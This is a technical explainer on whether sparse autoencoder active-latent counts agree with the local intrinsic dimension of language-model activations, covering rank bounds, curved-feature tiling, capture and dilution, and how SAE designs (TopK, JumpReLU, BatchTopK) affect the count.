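# Do the number of active sparse autoencoder latents and the local intrinsic dimension of activations agree, token by token?

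## The question and the quantities it compares

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. Researchers who study how these models work internally often want to know how complex a given activation is. They might ask, for example, whether the vector for a comma is much simpler than the vector for a technical term halfway through a proof.

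The number of active sparse autoencoder latents and the local intrinsic dimension are both often treated as measures of complexity, and each gives one number per token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few parts, one for each active latent, and the first measure counts those parts. Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary close to the given one. It needs only distances between activations, not a second network. The question is whether the two numbers rise and fall together from token to token. Surprisal, which measures how unexpected the token was to the model, also matters because it could plausibly raise both numbers at once.

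### The sparse autoencoder and its active count

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ consisting mostly of zeros, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the standard version, which for the $j$-th entry of $z$ comes to

$$z_j = \max(0,\; e_j \cdot (x - b) + c_j)$$

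and for the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ to

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The vectors $e_j$, $d_j$ and $b$ and the numbers $c_j$ are learned in training. The maximum, known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*. Latent $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$ and a strength $z_j$ that varies from token to token. The second equation, the decoder, is therefore a weighted sum over a dictionary of directions. The dictionary can be very large. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total strength of the latents, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero latent corresponds to something a person could name, such as "this text is in French".

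Suppose the SAE reconstructs a token's activation as $b + 3.0\,d_{17} + 1.2\,d_{402} + 0.1\,d_{9001}$. The *support* of that token is the set of latents with nonzero strength, {17, 402, 9001}, and its *active count* is 3. Latent 9001 contributes very little to the sum, but it adds one to the count, just as latent 17 does. Another token could have the same active count with a completely different support.

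Papers usually write the active count as $L_0$, after the mathematical notation for the number of nonzero entries in a vector. They often use the same symbol for the *average L0*, which is the active count averaged over many tokens. An SAE with an average L0 of 40 might use 12 latents on one token and 90 on the next. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) points out that everyone who trains an SAE has to choose a target for this average. The general level of the count is therefore partly the researcher's choice, and we can learn about individual tokens only from the variation around it. The TopK design keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the active count is $k$ for practically every token and there is almost no variation to learn from.

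### Intrinsic dimension, and why it can differ from point to point

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the effective number of degrees of freedom needed to describe the structure of the data.

The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of coordinates needed to locate its near neighbours. For example, a few thousand points in a room could lie half along a taut wire and half on a sheet of paper, with the wire running into the paper at one spot. Every point has three coordinates in the room. But a point on the wire has neighbours only ahead of it and behind it, so the distance along the wire is enough to locate them, and the local dimension is 1. On the paper, locating neighbours takes two numbers, so the local dimension is 2. No single dimension suits the whole cloud,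 since the average, 1.5, describes neither the wire nor the paper. Near the spot where the two meet, a point has neighbours on both, and its local dimension depends on how large a neighbourhood is used.

If we roll the paper into a tube, its local dimension is still 2, because two numbers still locate any point on it. But a method that only counts the straight directions in which the whole cloud of points spreads would give 3, because the tube extends in all three directions of the room. This global, linear count is called the *effective rank*, and in language models it can be far from the local dimension. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) puts the local dimension of the activations in a text at around 10 and the global linear dimension at around 60.

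Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, give good evidence that a language model's input embeddings form a cloud with different dimensions in different places, like the wire and the paper. Input embeddings are the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each entry of its vocabulary before any context comes in. In GPT-2, the histogram of local dimensions had at least three separate peaks, and the estimate near the token "#" was about 53. In Mistral 7B, they found tokens that seem to lie at pinch points, narrow necks joining wider parts of the cloud, much like the spot where the wire meets the paper. Context reshapes these vectors at every later layer, so the result may not hold for activations, but it is a reason not to assume that their dimension is constant. Mathematicians call a space assembled from smooth pieces of different dimension a stratified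 space, and Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, conjecture that the outputs of a language model's last layer form one.

Given an SAE, a single activation is enough to compute an active count, but local dimension describes how an activation's neighbours lie around it, so it also depends on the *point cloud* chosen to supply those neighbours. The choice can reverse a result. When Osman and colleagues sampled 10,000 nouns and 10,000 prepositions from ordinary text, the nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer of the model Qwen3-8B. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When they cut both classes to 25 words, with 400 occurrences of each word, the prepositions had the higher dimension. These were estimates for whole samples, but a per-token estimate depends on its neighbours in the same way. A token's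 local dimension is therefore relative to a particular set of other activations and a particular distance.

### Surprisal

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, given everything before it:

$$s_t = -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, no longer its activation, and the result is in bits. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 after "the cat sat on the", and the next word is "mat", the surprisal is 1 bit. If the next word is "piano", to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, the surprisal is about 10 bits. A token given a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces the measure's use in the study of human reading to a 2001 proposal by Hale that the difficulty of processing a word is proportional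 to its surprisal.

The model processes token $t$ before producing the activation at position $t$, so the surprisal of that token comes from the prediction made one position earlier. The activation at position $t$ feeds the prediction of token $t+1$, and the uncertainty of that prediction is its entropy. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) treats surprisal and entropy as separate quantities and tests for each separately in the same activations. A token can easily be high on one and low on the other. For example, a rare surname may have high surprisal but be followed by a low-entropy prediction because the next token is almost certainly a comma.

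### Why the count and the dimension should agree

The case for agreement starts from a model of activations as sums of features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a general form of this model, in which only a few features are present on any one token and feature $i$ varies within its own subspace of dimension $d_i$. In the simplest case, every $d_i$ is 1, so each feature is a single direction with a strength, and the SAE has found exactly one latent for each feature.

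In that case, the decoder equation gives the dimension. Suppose a token's support is fixed and only the strengths change. With one active latent, the reconstruction moves along a line. With two, it moves within a plane, and with $k$, within a flat $k$-dimensional space, provided that the $k$ decoder directions are linearly independent and the strengths can change separately. The points on the wire would be tokens with one active latent, and the points on the paper would be tokens with two. A token with 12 active latents would lie in a region where activations can vary in 12 independent ways, so its active count would equal its local dimension.

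The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a similar motivation for sparse codes. Someone compressing data usually does not know its intrinsic dimension in advance, and no single small code suits data that mix several low-dimensional pieces. A long code with few nonzero entries can use different entries for different pieces. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, add that the number of nonzero entries can grow and shrink with the complexity of the sample. In their example, an image of a handwritten 1 probably needs fewer degrees of freedom than an image of an 8.

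The argument is good, but it depends on all of its conditions. If two latents always rise and fall together, for example, the active count includes both, but they add only one direction in which the activation can vary.

Some recent SAE designs are based on this expectation or a looser form of it. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to choose the number of active latents for each input, and cites local intrinsic dimension as the reason. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) gives more latents to texts that score as more complex on a scale derived from another language model's ratings. Neither team estimated the dimension of the activations, and nobody appears to have published the token-by-token correlation between active count and local dimension.

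### The closest published comparisons

Lu and colleagues used synthetic data, where the true dimension is known. They generated points on three flat 4-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space and trained three kinds of SAE on them. The SAEs used between 7 and 11 latents per subspace. Lu and colleagues counted latents over a whole subspace, after averaging each latent's strength over many points, so the count can exceed 4 even when the number of latents active on each point is correct. The TopK SAE could use only 4 latents on any one point, so its active count was right by construction, but its counts for the three subspaces were 10, 10 and 7 because it used different latents in different parts of the same subspace.

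Their harder test, on two curved surfaces of dimension 5 and two of dimension 10, gives more reason to expect a correlation. The SAEs again used too many latents, from 10 to 39, but every kind of SAE used more of them on both ten-dimensional surfaces than on either five-dimensional one. A latent count can therefore be a very poor estimate of dimension and still have a high rank correlation with it, because rank correlation depends only on order.

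Li and Sarwate studied real language models using short texts from six collections of reviews, tweets and news. They sorted each model's last-layer vectors into five groups and reported each group's dimension and the average sparsity level of the small dictionaries their system assigned to it. They did not correlate the two measures, but the reported values can be compared. In RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, the five groups fall in the same order on both measures. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two orders agree loosely. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they are roughly reversed, and the group with the second-highest dimension, 9, has the lowest sparsity level.

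The comparison covers only five groups, and neither measure is exactly the one in question. The dimension was the number of linear directions needed to capture 75% of a group's variance, which would be too high for a curved group. The sparsity levels were chosen from preset values between 8 and 32, in steps of 4, and the dictionaries had only 32 entries. The agreement in RoBERTa and the reversal in the DeepSeek model are therefore both weak evidence. The results do rule out a link so obvious that any reasonable pair of measures would show it.

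### Three pairings

The main comparison is between active count and local dimension, token by token. Surprisal adds two more.

The number of active latents might rise with surprisal because an unexpected token brings more new information, which the activation then has to hold. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) offers a hint of this, though it measures optimisation steps rather than active latents. Its method compresses a text into a single vector, one token at a time, and the number of steps each new token needs depends more on its surprisal than on its position in the text.

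Pedashenko and colleagues found almost no correlation between a text's intrinsic dimension and the model's prediction loss once they controlled for length, which is evidence against a link between local dimension and surprisal. But one number per text can easily hide a relation among its tokens, so the token-level question remains open. It matters for the main comparison because, if surprising tokens tend to have both more active latents and higher local dimension, the two measures will correlate across a corpus even if they are unrelated among tokens of equal surprisal.

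## When the active count should equal the local dimension

Take a token whose activation $x$ has $k$ active latents, and call its support $S$. Suppose that its nearest neighbours have the same support. Put the $k$ decoder directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $D_S$, and the $k$ strengths in a vector $z_S$. The decoder equation becomes $\hat{x} = b + D_S z_S$, and the reconstructions of $x$ and a neighbour $x'$ differ by

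$$\hat{x}' - \hat{x} = D_S\,(z'_S - z_S)$$

The bias $b$ cancels, so the reconstruction changes only when the strengths change, and the change is always a linear combination of the columns of $D_S$.

### The rank argument

The reconstructions fill a flat patch of dimension $k$ if the strengths can change independently and the decoder columns are linearly independent. If the strengths can change independently but the columns are linearly dependent, the dimension of the patch is the rank of $D_S$, the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent. The rank cannot exceed $k$, so the active count is an upper bound on the patch's dimension.

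Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) state the condition on the strengths precisely in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They picture an SAE as a set of flat patches laid against a curved surface and ask when two training runs on the same data must find the same patches. Their proof assumes "sufficient diversity", meaning that for every set of active latents that occurs, the strengths cover a region of positive volume, with a probability density above some positive floor. No latent can then be constant across the region, and no group of latents can move in lockstep. They did not test this on a language model, so it remains an assumption for real activations.

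When it fails, a slightly longer formula gives the dimension. Suppose that the strengths near $z_S$ can change in only $r$ independent ways. Write each way as a list of $k$ numbers, one for the change in each strength, and make these lists the columns of a matrix $V$. Then

$$\text{dimension of the patch} = \operatorname{rank}(D_S V) \le \min(r,\ \operatorname{rank} D_S) \le k$$

### Where the dimension falls below the count

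Suppose 40 latents are active on a token. Across the token's neighbours, 25 of these latents keep practically the same strength, 10 vary freely, and 5 rise and fall together in fixed proportion. The 25 constant latents add nothing to the differences between neighbours, the 10 free latents add 10 directions, and the 5 that move together add one, the weighted sum of their decoder columns. $V$ therefore has 11 columns. If the decoder columns are linearly independent, the local dimension is 11, while the active count is 40.

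Another token might have 20 active latents, of which 5 are constant and 15 vary freely, so its local dimension is 15. This token has half as many active latents as the first but a higher local dimension, and the bound holds for both.

Constant latents are probably common, because a latent only has to be constant within the neighbourhood. A latent for French text might have strengths from 0 to 8 over a whole corpus. But activations that differ by 8 along one direction are unlikely to be nearest neighbours, so a French token's neighbours will mostly be other French tokens on which the latent has a similar strength. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* starts from an extreme case, a model in which every feature is either absent or present at a strength of exactly 1. Each support then corresponds to a single point, and the dimension of its patch is 0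 whether the active count is 3 or 300. Any local dimension above 0 would have to come from neighbours with other supports.

Linearly dependent decoder columns lower the dimension further. If one of the 10 free latents in the first example had a decoder direction equal to the sum of two others, the dimension would be 10 instead of 11. But 40 columns can easily be linearly independent in a 768-dimensional activation space, and there is some evidence that they mostly are.

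Nelson and colleagues measured how far the decoder columns of strongly responding latents are from perpendicular. For perpendicular columns of unit length, every eigenvalue of $D_S^\top D_S$ is 1, and each redundant column produces an eigenvalue of 0. Their score is the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1. They trained a TopK SAE with $k = 40$ on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and scored the 80 latents that responded most to each token, twice as many as the SAE keeps active. The score was 0.183, compared with about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, which are almost certainly independent. Eighty columns with a score of 0.183 must have rank at least $80/1.183$, or about 68, so exact dependence can remove at most about 12 of the 80 dimensions and probably removes far fewer.

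A whole dictionary is more redundant than the latents active on one token. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, grouped the decoder directions of two published SAEs into clusters of similar directions and counted the principal components needed to capture 80% of the variance within each cluster. The median ratio of latents to components was 2.18 for the SAE on GPT-2 and 1.67 for the one on Mistral-7B. This redundancy lowers the rank of the active decoder directions only if several members of a cluster are active on the same token. If they are active on different tokens, the directions active on each token can still be linearly independent.

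### Where the dimension exceeds the count

The active count describes one token, and tokens with similar activations may use different latents. For example, activations might fill a flat disc, while the SAE has 24 decoder directions spaced evenly around the disc and can use only one latent at a time. Every token then has an active count of 1, but the activations have a local dimension of 2. The strength of the active latent represents distance from the centre, but the SAE can represent the angle only by switching latents. Its reconstruction of a point midway between two directions is off by about 13% of the point's distance from the centre.

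A milder form of this happens wherever a latent is about to switch on. Suppose a latent is zero on a token but active on half of the token's neighbours. Those neighbours vary in a direction that the token's own support lacks. In the earlier picture of the wire and the sheet of paper, this token is a point on the wire right beside the paper. Its active count is 1, but many of its neighbours lie on the paper.

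Reconstruction error can also raise the local dimension. The rank argument limits the dimension of the reconstructions $\hat{x}$, but researchers normally estimate local dimension from the activations $x$. The reconstruction error can vary in directions outside the span of $D_S$, as can noise in the dimension estimate. In recent SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, discussed below, the error is typically between 12% and 16% of the variance.

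### What Proposition 4.2 proves

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, prove that supports have to change when an SAE's budget is too small. They studied this because they had found that the dimension of activations grows with position in a text, while a fixed budget does not.

In their Proposition 4.2, the activations lie on a smooth surface whose tangent space at $x$ (the flat space that best fits the surface there) has dimension $m$. If the SAE has a low reconstruction error and $K \le m$ active latents, then some neighbourhood of $x$ contains two points with different sets of active latents.

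The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the activations near $x$ spread over $m$ dimensions, with $m$ greater than $K$, and that they all have the same support. The decoder is linear once the support is fixed, so the reconstructions lie in a flat region of dimension $K$ and can't stay close to all the activations. This contradicts the assumption that the error is low, so the supports must differ somewhere near $x$.

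This argument covers $K < m$ but not $K = m$, and a flat patch shows that the proposition is false in the second case. Let the activations be all the points

$$x = b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ each range from 1 to 2, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two linearly independent decoder directions. The patch is two-dimensional, so $m = 2$. An SAE with $K = 2$ can rebuild every point exactly by setting the strengths of the two latents to $a_1$ and $a_2$. The support is the same everywhere. When Lubana and colleagues restate the proposition in their appendix, just before the proof, the condition is $K < m$, and that version is the one to use.

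Still, $K = m$ is often not enough. The flat patch above lies in a plane that passes through $b$, but other patches may lie in planes that don't. Consider a straight line of activations that misses $b$. The line has dimension 1, but a single latent can produce only points on a ray that starts at $b$, and that ray meets the line at most once. Rebuilding a stretch of the line takes two active latents, in effect one to get from $b$ to the line and one to move along it. All tokens share a single $b$, so it cannot lie in the plane of every patch.

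Curvature also limits how far points with a shared support can lie from $x$, though less than a missing dimension does. If $K < m$, the limit is about the permitted error $\varepsilon$. If $K = m$ and the active latents span the tangent plane, it is roughly $\sqrt{2R\varepsilon}$, where $R$ is the radius of curvature. With $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 0.14, some fourteen times as far. Neighbours are therefore less likely to share a support in a sparse point cloud, where they are further apart.

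The proposition requires only that the two supports differ by at least one latent. Lubana and colleagues illustrate it with a picture in which nearby points share no active latents, which is a stronger claim than they prove.

The corrected proposition, read in reverse, is the rank bound. If all of a token's neighbours activate the same latents and the SAE reconstructs them with little error, the active count is at least the local dimension.

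### Curved features

A feature such as the day of the week may trace a circle in activation space, and no single direction can represent a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* describes small ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle in a plane. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into arcs, and each latent was active on its own arc. Covering a curved feature this way is called *tiling*. The loss fell slightly as the arcs became shorter, and it kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle.

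The penalty on total strength explains why shorter arcs help. Suppose $N$ decoder directions are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest directions. For a point midway between them, the two strengths add up to

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/N)}$$

The total strength needed is 1.41 with 4 latents, 1.08 with 8 and 1.009 with 24. A latent pointing straight at the point would need a strength of 1, so with 24 latents, adding such a latent would reduce the total by only 0.009.

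In this idealised version, the number of latents used over the whole circle grows from 4 to 24, but almost every point has exactly 2 active latents, whatever $N$ is. The local dimension is 1 throughout. Researchers who study curved features usually report the number of latents used over the whole shape, as Lu and colleagues did for their subspaces. That total can grow while the active count stays the same, so it is of little use for judging whether the active count agrees with local dimension.

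In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text of fixed width, which requires it to track how many characters the current line already contains. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in 6 dimensions. They then used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once. Ten of its latents cover the curve, and their active ranges overlap. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At any count, only 2 or 3 of the ten are active.

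This single feature therefore has a linear dimension of 6 and a local dimension of 1 along the curve, and it uses ten latents, of which 2 or 3 are active at a time. The active latents also vary together, though less obviously than in the worked example. As the line gets longer, one latent fades while the next grows, so the strengths of both depend on the line's length.

The gap between two active latents and a local dimension of 1 may close if the strength of the whole feature also varies. Gurnee and colleagues point out that every feature has a magnitude, which here reflects the model's confidence about the count. If that confidence varies among a token's neighbours, the activations can move towards or away from the origin as well as along the curve. The local dimension is then 2, which two active latents can match.

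The same reasoning extends to surfaces. If an SAE tiles an $m$-dimensional surface neatly, it rebuilds each point from the $m + 1$ latents around it, just as a triangular tile on a two-dimensional surface has three corners. For an activation that is a sum of $F$ such features with dimensions $m_1, \dots, m_F$, the ideal active count is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{F} (m_i + 1) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} m_i + F$$

If the features lie in independent subspaces and have fixed magnitudes, the local dimension is the sum of the features' own dimensions, and the active count exceeds it by the number of features. Twenty active latents could represent ten curves, with a local dimension of 10, or four four-dimensional surfaces, with a local dimension of 16. If all the magnitudes vary freely, the local dimension is 20 in both cases. So tiling alone does not make the two measures disagree, and how much the magnitudes vary among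 neighbours matters at least as much.

### Why the sparsity penalty works against agreement

Real SAEs need not tile neatly, because their training does not reward matching the active count to the dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi analyse a feature that covers a sphere of fixed radius in a subspace of dimension $d$. A dictionary with $d$ perpendicular directions can already reconstruct every point on the sphere, but they prove that adding any other direction from the subspace still lowers the average loss, provided that the penalty is not too heavy and the strengths are optimal for each input.

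A point of length 1 that lies equally far along 16 perpendicular directions shows why. Rebuilding it from those directions takes 16 active latents, each with a strength of 0.25, for a total strength of 4. If the SAE has an extra latent pointing straight at the point, one active latent with a strength of 1 is enough. The active count falls from 16 to 1, but the local dimension around the point does not change. Other points on the same sphere, further from the extra direction, still need many latents, so the count varies with where the dictionary's directions lie, while the dimension is the same everywhere. This variation can only weaken a correlation across tokens. The proof covers SAEs with a penalty on total strength, but not TopK SAEs.

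The two measures are more likely to agree when a feature's magnitude varies. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, SAEs were trained on points from hollow spheres, and for spheres of higher dimension the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When the points instead lay anywhere between distances of 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about $2d$ latents, where $d$ is the dimension of the space that contains the feature. This held for both ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent stays at zero until it passes a learned threshold. The likely solution is two latents for each axis, one pointing each way, because latents cannot take negative values. At a typical point, one latent of each pair would be active, giving an active count of $d$. The points fill a thick shell whose local dimension is also $d$, so the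 two measures would agree exactly.

This seems to conflict with the theorem, since extra directions should lower the loss at each radius separately. The encoder probably explains the conflict. Dalili and Mahdavi assume optimal strengths for every input, but a standard SAE must compute each strength from one weighted sum and a threshold. At a fixed radius, a threshold can confine a latent to a chosen arc. When the radius varies, a long activation passes the threshold over a wider arc than a short one, so the tiles no longer fit together.

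Language model activations presumably vary in magnitude, which would favour the solution with two latents per axis, but the character-count latents tile their curve anyway. One difference is that the toy features were spheres, while the character-count curve winds through 6 dimensions. The paper on scaling leaves open whether features that ripple through many dimensions behave like its toy examples.

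There is some evidence against very fine tiling in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional feature, many decoder directions would be nearly parallel to their nearest neighbour. In these SAEs, nearest neighbours were more similar than random directions would be, but few were nearly parallel. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In one of these, which had 262,000 latents, that neighbour was always dead, meaning it never became active in over 250 million tokens. This evidence doesn't count against coarse tiling by ten or so latents, because their directions need not be nearly parallel.

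### When the budget is too small for the feature

The wheel with 24 spokes illustrates a general cost. With one active latent at a time, halving the worst error on a disc takes twice as many spokes. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a version for features of any dimension. Let a feature have length $t$ and fill at least a small cap of a sphere in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and let $k$ be the number of latents that may be active on it at once. If $k$ is less than $d$, then to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the dictionary needs at least

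$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions for that feature alone, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a four-dimensional feature and a budget of one latent, halving the error multiplies this minimum by 8. With two latents, the factor is 2, and with three it is about 1.26. With four, the problem disappears, because four directions rebuild the feature exactly.

Proposition 4.2 proves that supports must change when the budget is below the dimension, and this theorem gives the number of latents required. But a dictionary has a limited number of latents, so a trained SAE may have a larger error instead. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on synthetic data with 256 features, whose dimensions ranged from 1 to 16. Each activation was the sum of four features in a 768-dimensional space, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, of which either 64 or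 32 were active at a time, on about 12 million of these activations. For each feature, they then counted the latents that accounted for 90% of what the SAE contributed to the feature's subspace.

With 64 active latents, features of dimension 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 took up 2.0, 8.1, 17.9, 25.9 and 31.8 latents, or about two per dimension, as in the thick shells. If each pair again consists of opposite directions, about half of a feature's latents are active on any one input, so the feature adds about as many active latents as it has dimensions.

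With 32 active latents, little changed for features of up to 12 dimensions, but the SAE spread the 16-dimensional features over 646.8 latents, up from 31.8. The variance it explained within their subspaces fell from 92.6% to 47.1%. A budget of active latents that suits most tokens can therefore fail on the most complex ones, where a measure of complexity should be highest.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

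Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the arrangement of latents that would be easiest to interpret. They say that an SAE *captures* a shape when one fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. The number of latents in the group can't exceed the number of dimensions of the flat space containing the shape, which is 2 for a circle, 3 for a helix and 4 for a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut).

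The local dimension of a circle or helix is 1, and that of a torus is 2. On a captured helix, the strengths of three latents all depend on a single position along the curve. So even in this simplest case, the active count matches the feature's linear dimension and exceeds its local dimension. Capture makes the active count equal the local dimension only for flat shapes such as a disc, whose linear and local dimensions are both 2.

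Bhalla and colleagues also prove that an ideal sparse-coding procedure captures the shape if the shape lies in a $k$-dimensional flat space spanned by some $k$ decoder directions, the reconstruction error is low, and the absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$. Ordinary encoders are less capable than that procedure, and the similarity limit tightens from 0.2 for $k = 3$ to 0.032 for $k = 16$. A dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions cannot meet the limit for $k = 16$, so the guarantee is useful only for low-dimensional features.

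When the SAE doesn't capture the shape, it tiles it, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *shattering*, different regions of the shape activate nearly disjoint groups of latents. In *dilution*, the groups overlap heavily, but no small set of latents accounts for the whole shape. Shattering can make the active count lower than the local dimension, as with the spokes of the wheel, while dilution raises the count by adding redundant latents.

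To see which of these happens, they built a synthetic test from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and flat discs, with six variants of each. Each data point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes, in a 128-dimensional space with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million such points, with budgets from 3 to 25 active latents. At low budgets, latents were shared between several unrelated shapes and the shapes shattered, while at high budgets many redundant latents were active on each point. Their score for capture was highest near a budget of 4, but the latents sorted most cleanly into one group per shape at budgets of about 8 to 16.

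Because the dimensions of the shapes are known, we can compute a data point's local dimension by adding the dimensions of its four shapes. The result lies between 4 and 8 and averages 6.5. Capturing all four shapes would take 10.5 active latents on average, which is in the range where the latents sorted best. The SAEs' active counts ranged from 3 to 25 depending only on the budget, so the same data produced counts from less than half the average local dimension to almost four times that average. Within each SAE, the count was also the same for points of dimension 4 and points of dimension 8.

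Bhalla and colleagues then studied Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote families of sentences that differ in one quantity, such as a temperature, an age or a date, and recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence. The activations formed lines, circles and helices. They trained SAEs of five designs, mostly with budgets of 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and measured how well a limited number of latents could reconstruct each shape. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well past the number of latents that capture would need, and then levelled off. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. In the sentences about years, for example, most SAEs had some latents that became active every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

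Dalili and Mahdavi found something similar for months in Mistral-7B, where the twelve names form a ring. In a published SAE, they identified 77 latents that were active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens.

These numbers all describe a whole shape, so they don't show how many latents are active on a single token. Seventy-seven latents for twelve months could mean that each month has six or seven latents of its own, or that dozens are active on every month. The years are more informative. If a latent for the last digit and another for the decade are active on the same token, two latents describe a single position on a one-dimensional curve. Active counts therefore probably exceed local dimension in Llama too, but Bhalla and colleagues did not report the excess per token.

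### What the theory predicts for real tokens

Theory gives a bound under stated conditions. If a token's neighbours share its support, and the reconstruction error is small compared with the distances between them, then

$$\text{local dimension} \le \operatorname{rank} D_S \le \text{active count}$$

On a plot of local dimension (vertical axis) against active count (horizontal axis), tokens that meet these conditions should lie on or below the diagonal. A token well above the diagonal has neighbours with different sets of active latents, a large reconstruction error or an inaccurate dimension estimate.

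The bound will often be easy to satisfy. Pedashenko and colleagues estimated the local dimension of activations at around 10, while the budgets of the Llama SAEs started at 64. These numbers come from different models and settings, but with a gap that wide, finding nearly all tokens below the diagonal would be weak evidence for a real connection. Finding many tokens above it would be more informative, because it would mean the SAE was missing or splitting up much of the local structure.

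The dimension is not generally proportional to the active count. The ratio of dimension to active count was 11 to 40 in the worked example and 15 to 20 for the second token. It is 1 to 3 on a captured helix, 1 to 1 in a thick shell and 2 to 1 on the wheel with spokes. The two measures rise together across tokens only if the share of active latents that vary independently does not fall too quickly as the count rises, and the rank argument does not guarantee this. For example, long, information-rich contexts might switch on many latents that are constant among neighbours, which would raise the count but not the dimension.

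The theory suggests a better predictor of local dimension than the active count. For each token, we take its nearest neighbours and count the independent directions in which their reconstructions differ, ignoring directions with negligible variation. In the worked example, this gives 11 instead of 40. If this number follows local dimension across tokens and the active count does not, constant latents, linked latents and any dependent decoder directions account for the difference. If neither follows local dimension, the more likely causes are reconstruction error and curvature, because a linear count is too high wherever the neighbourhood is curved.

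## Choosing the autoencoder and reading its active count

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can give the same token very different active counts, mainly because SAE types use different rules for which latents stay active. For each latent $j$, the encoder first computes a *pre-activation*, $e_j \cdot (x - b) + c_j$. The rule then sets most pre-activations to zero, and it determines whether the count can vary and what makes it vary.

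### Fixed counts, penalties and thresholds

The active count of a TopK SAE is practically constant, so it cannot correlate with local intrinsic dimension. It varies only if $k$ is so large that some tokens have fewer than $k$ positive pre-activations. Yao and colleagues often saw this in Pythia-160M at $k = 640$, but not at values of $k$ from 20 to 320.

A researcher with only a TopK SAE can still get a count that varies between tokens by replacing the fixed $k$ with a constant threshold after training. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) did this with a threshold chosen to keep the average count the same, and the explained variance of its TopK SAE fell only from 0.8577 to 0.8511.

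A standard ReLU SAE penalizes the total strength of its latents, so a very weak latent adds almost nothing to the penalty and may stay active. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, warns that some of these weak latents may be false positives that inflate the active count.

JumpReLU SAEs remove weak latents by giving each latent its own learned threshold and penalising the number of active latents directly. This number can then adapt to each token, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, but users cannot set its average exactly. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested JumpReLU SAEs with a target average of 256 and noise added to their pre-activations. The averages were 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, and 30% above the target at another. Anyone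 using a JumpReLU SAE should therefore measure its average L0 on the text under study.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces a method that fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets individual tokens differ. Training keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so one token may get many more latents than another. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces this selection, so a token's count no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is the smallest value kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

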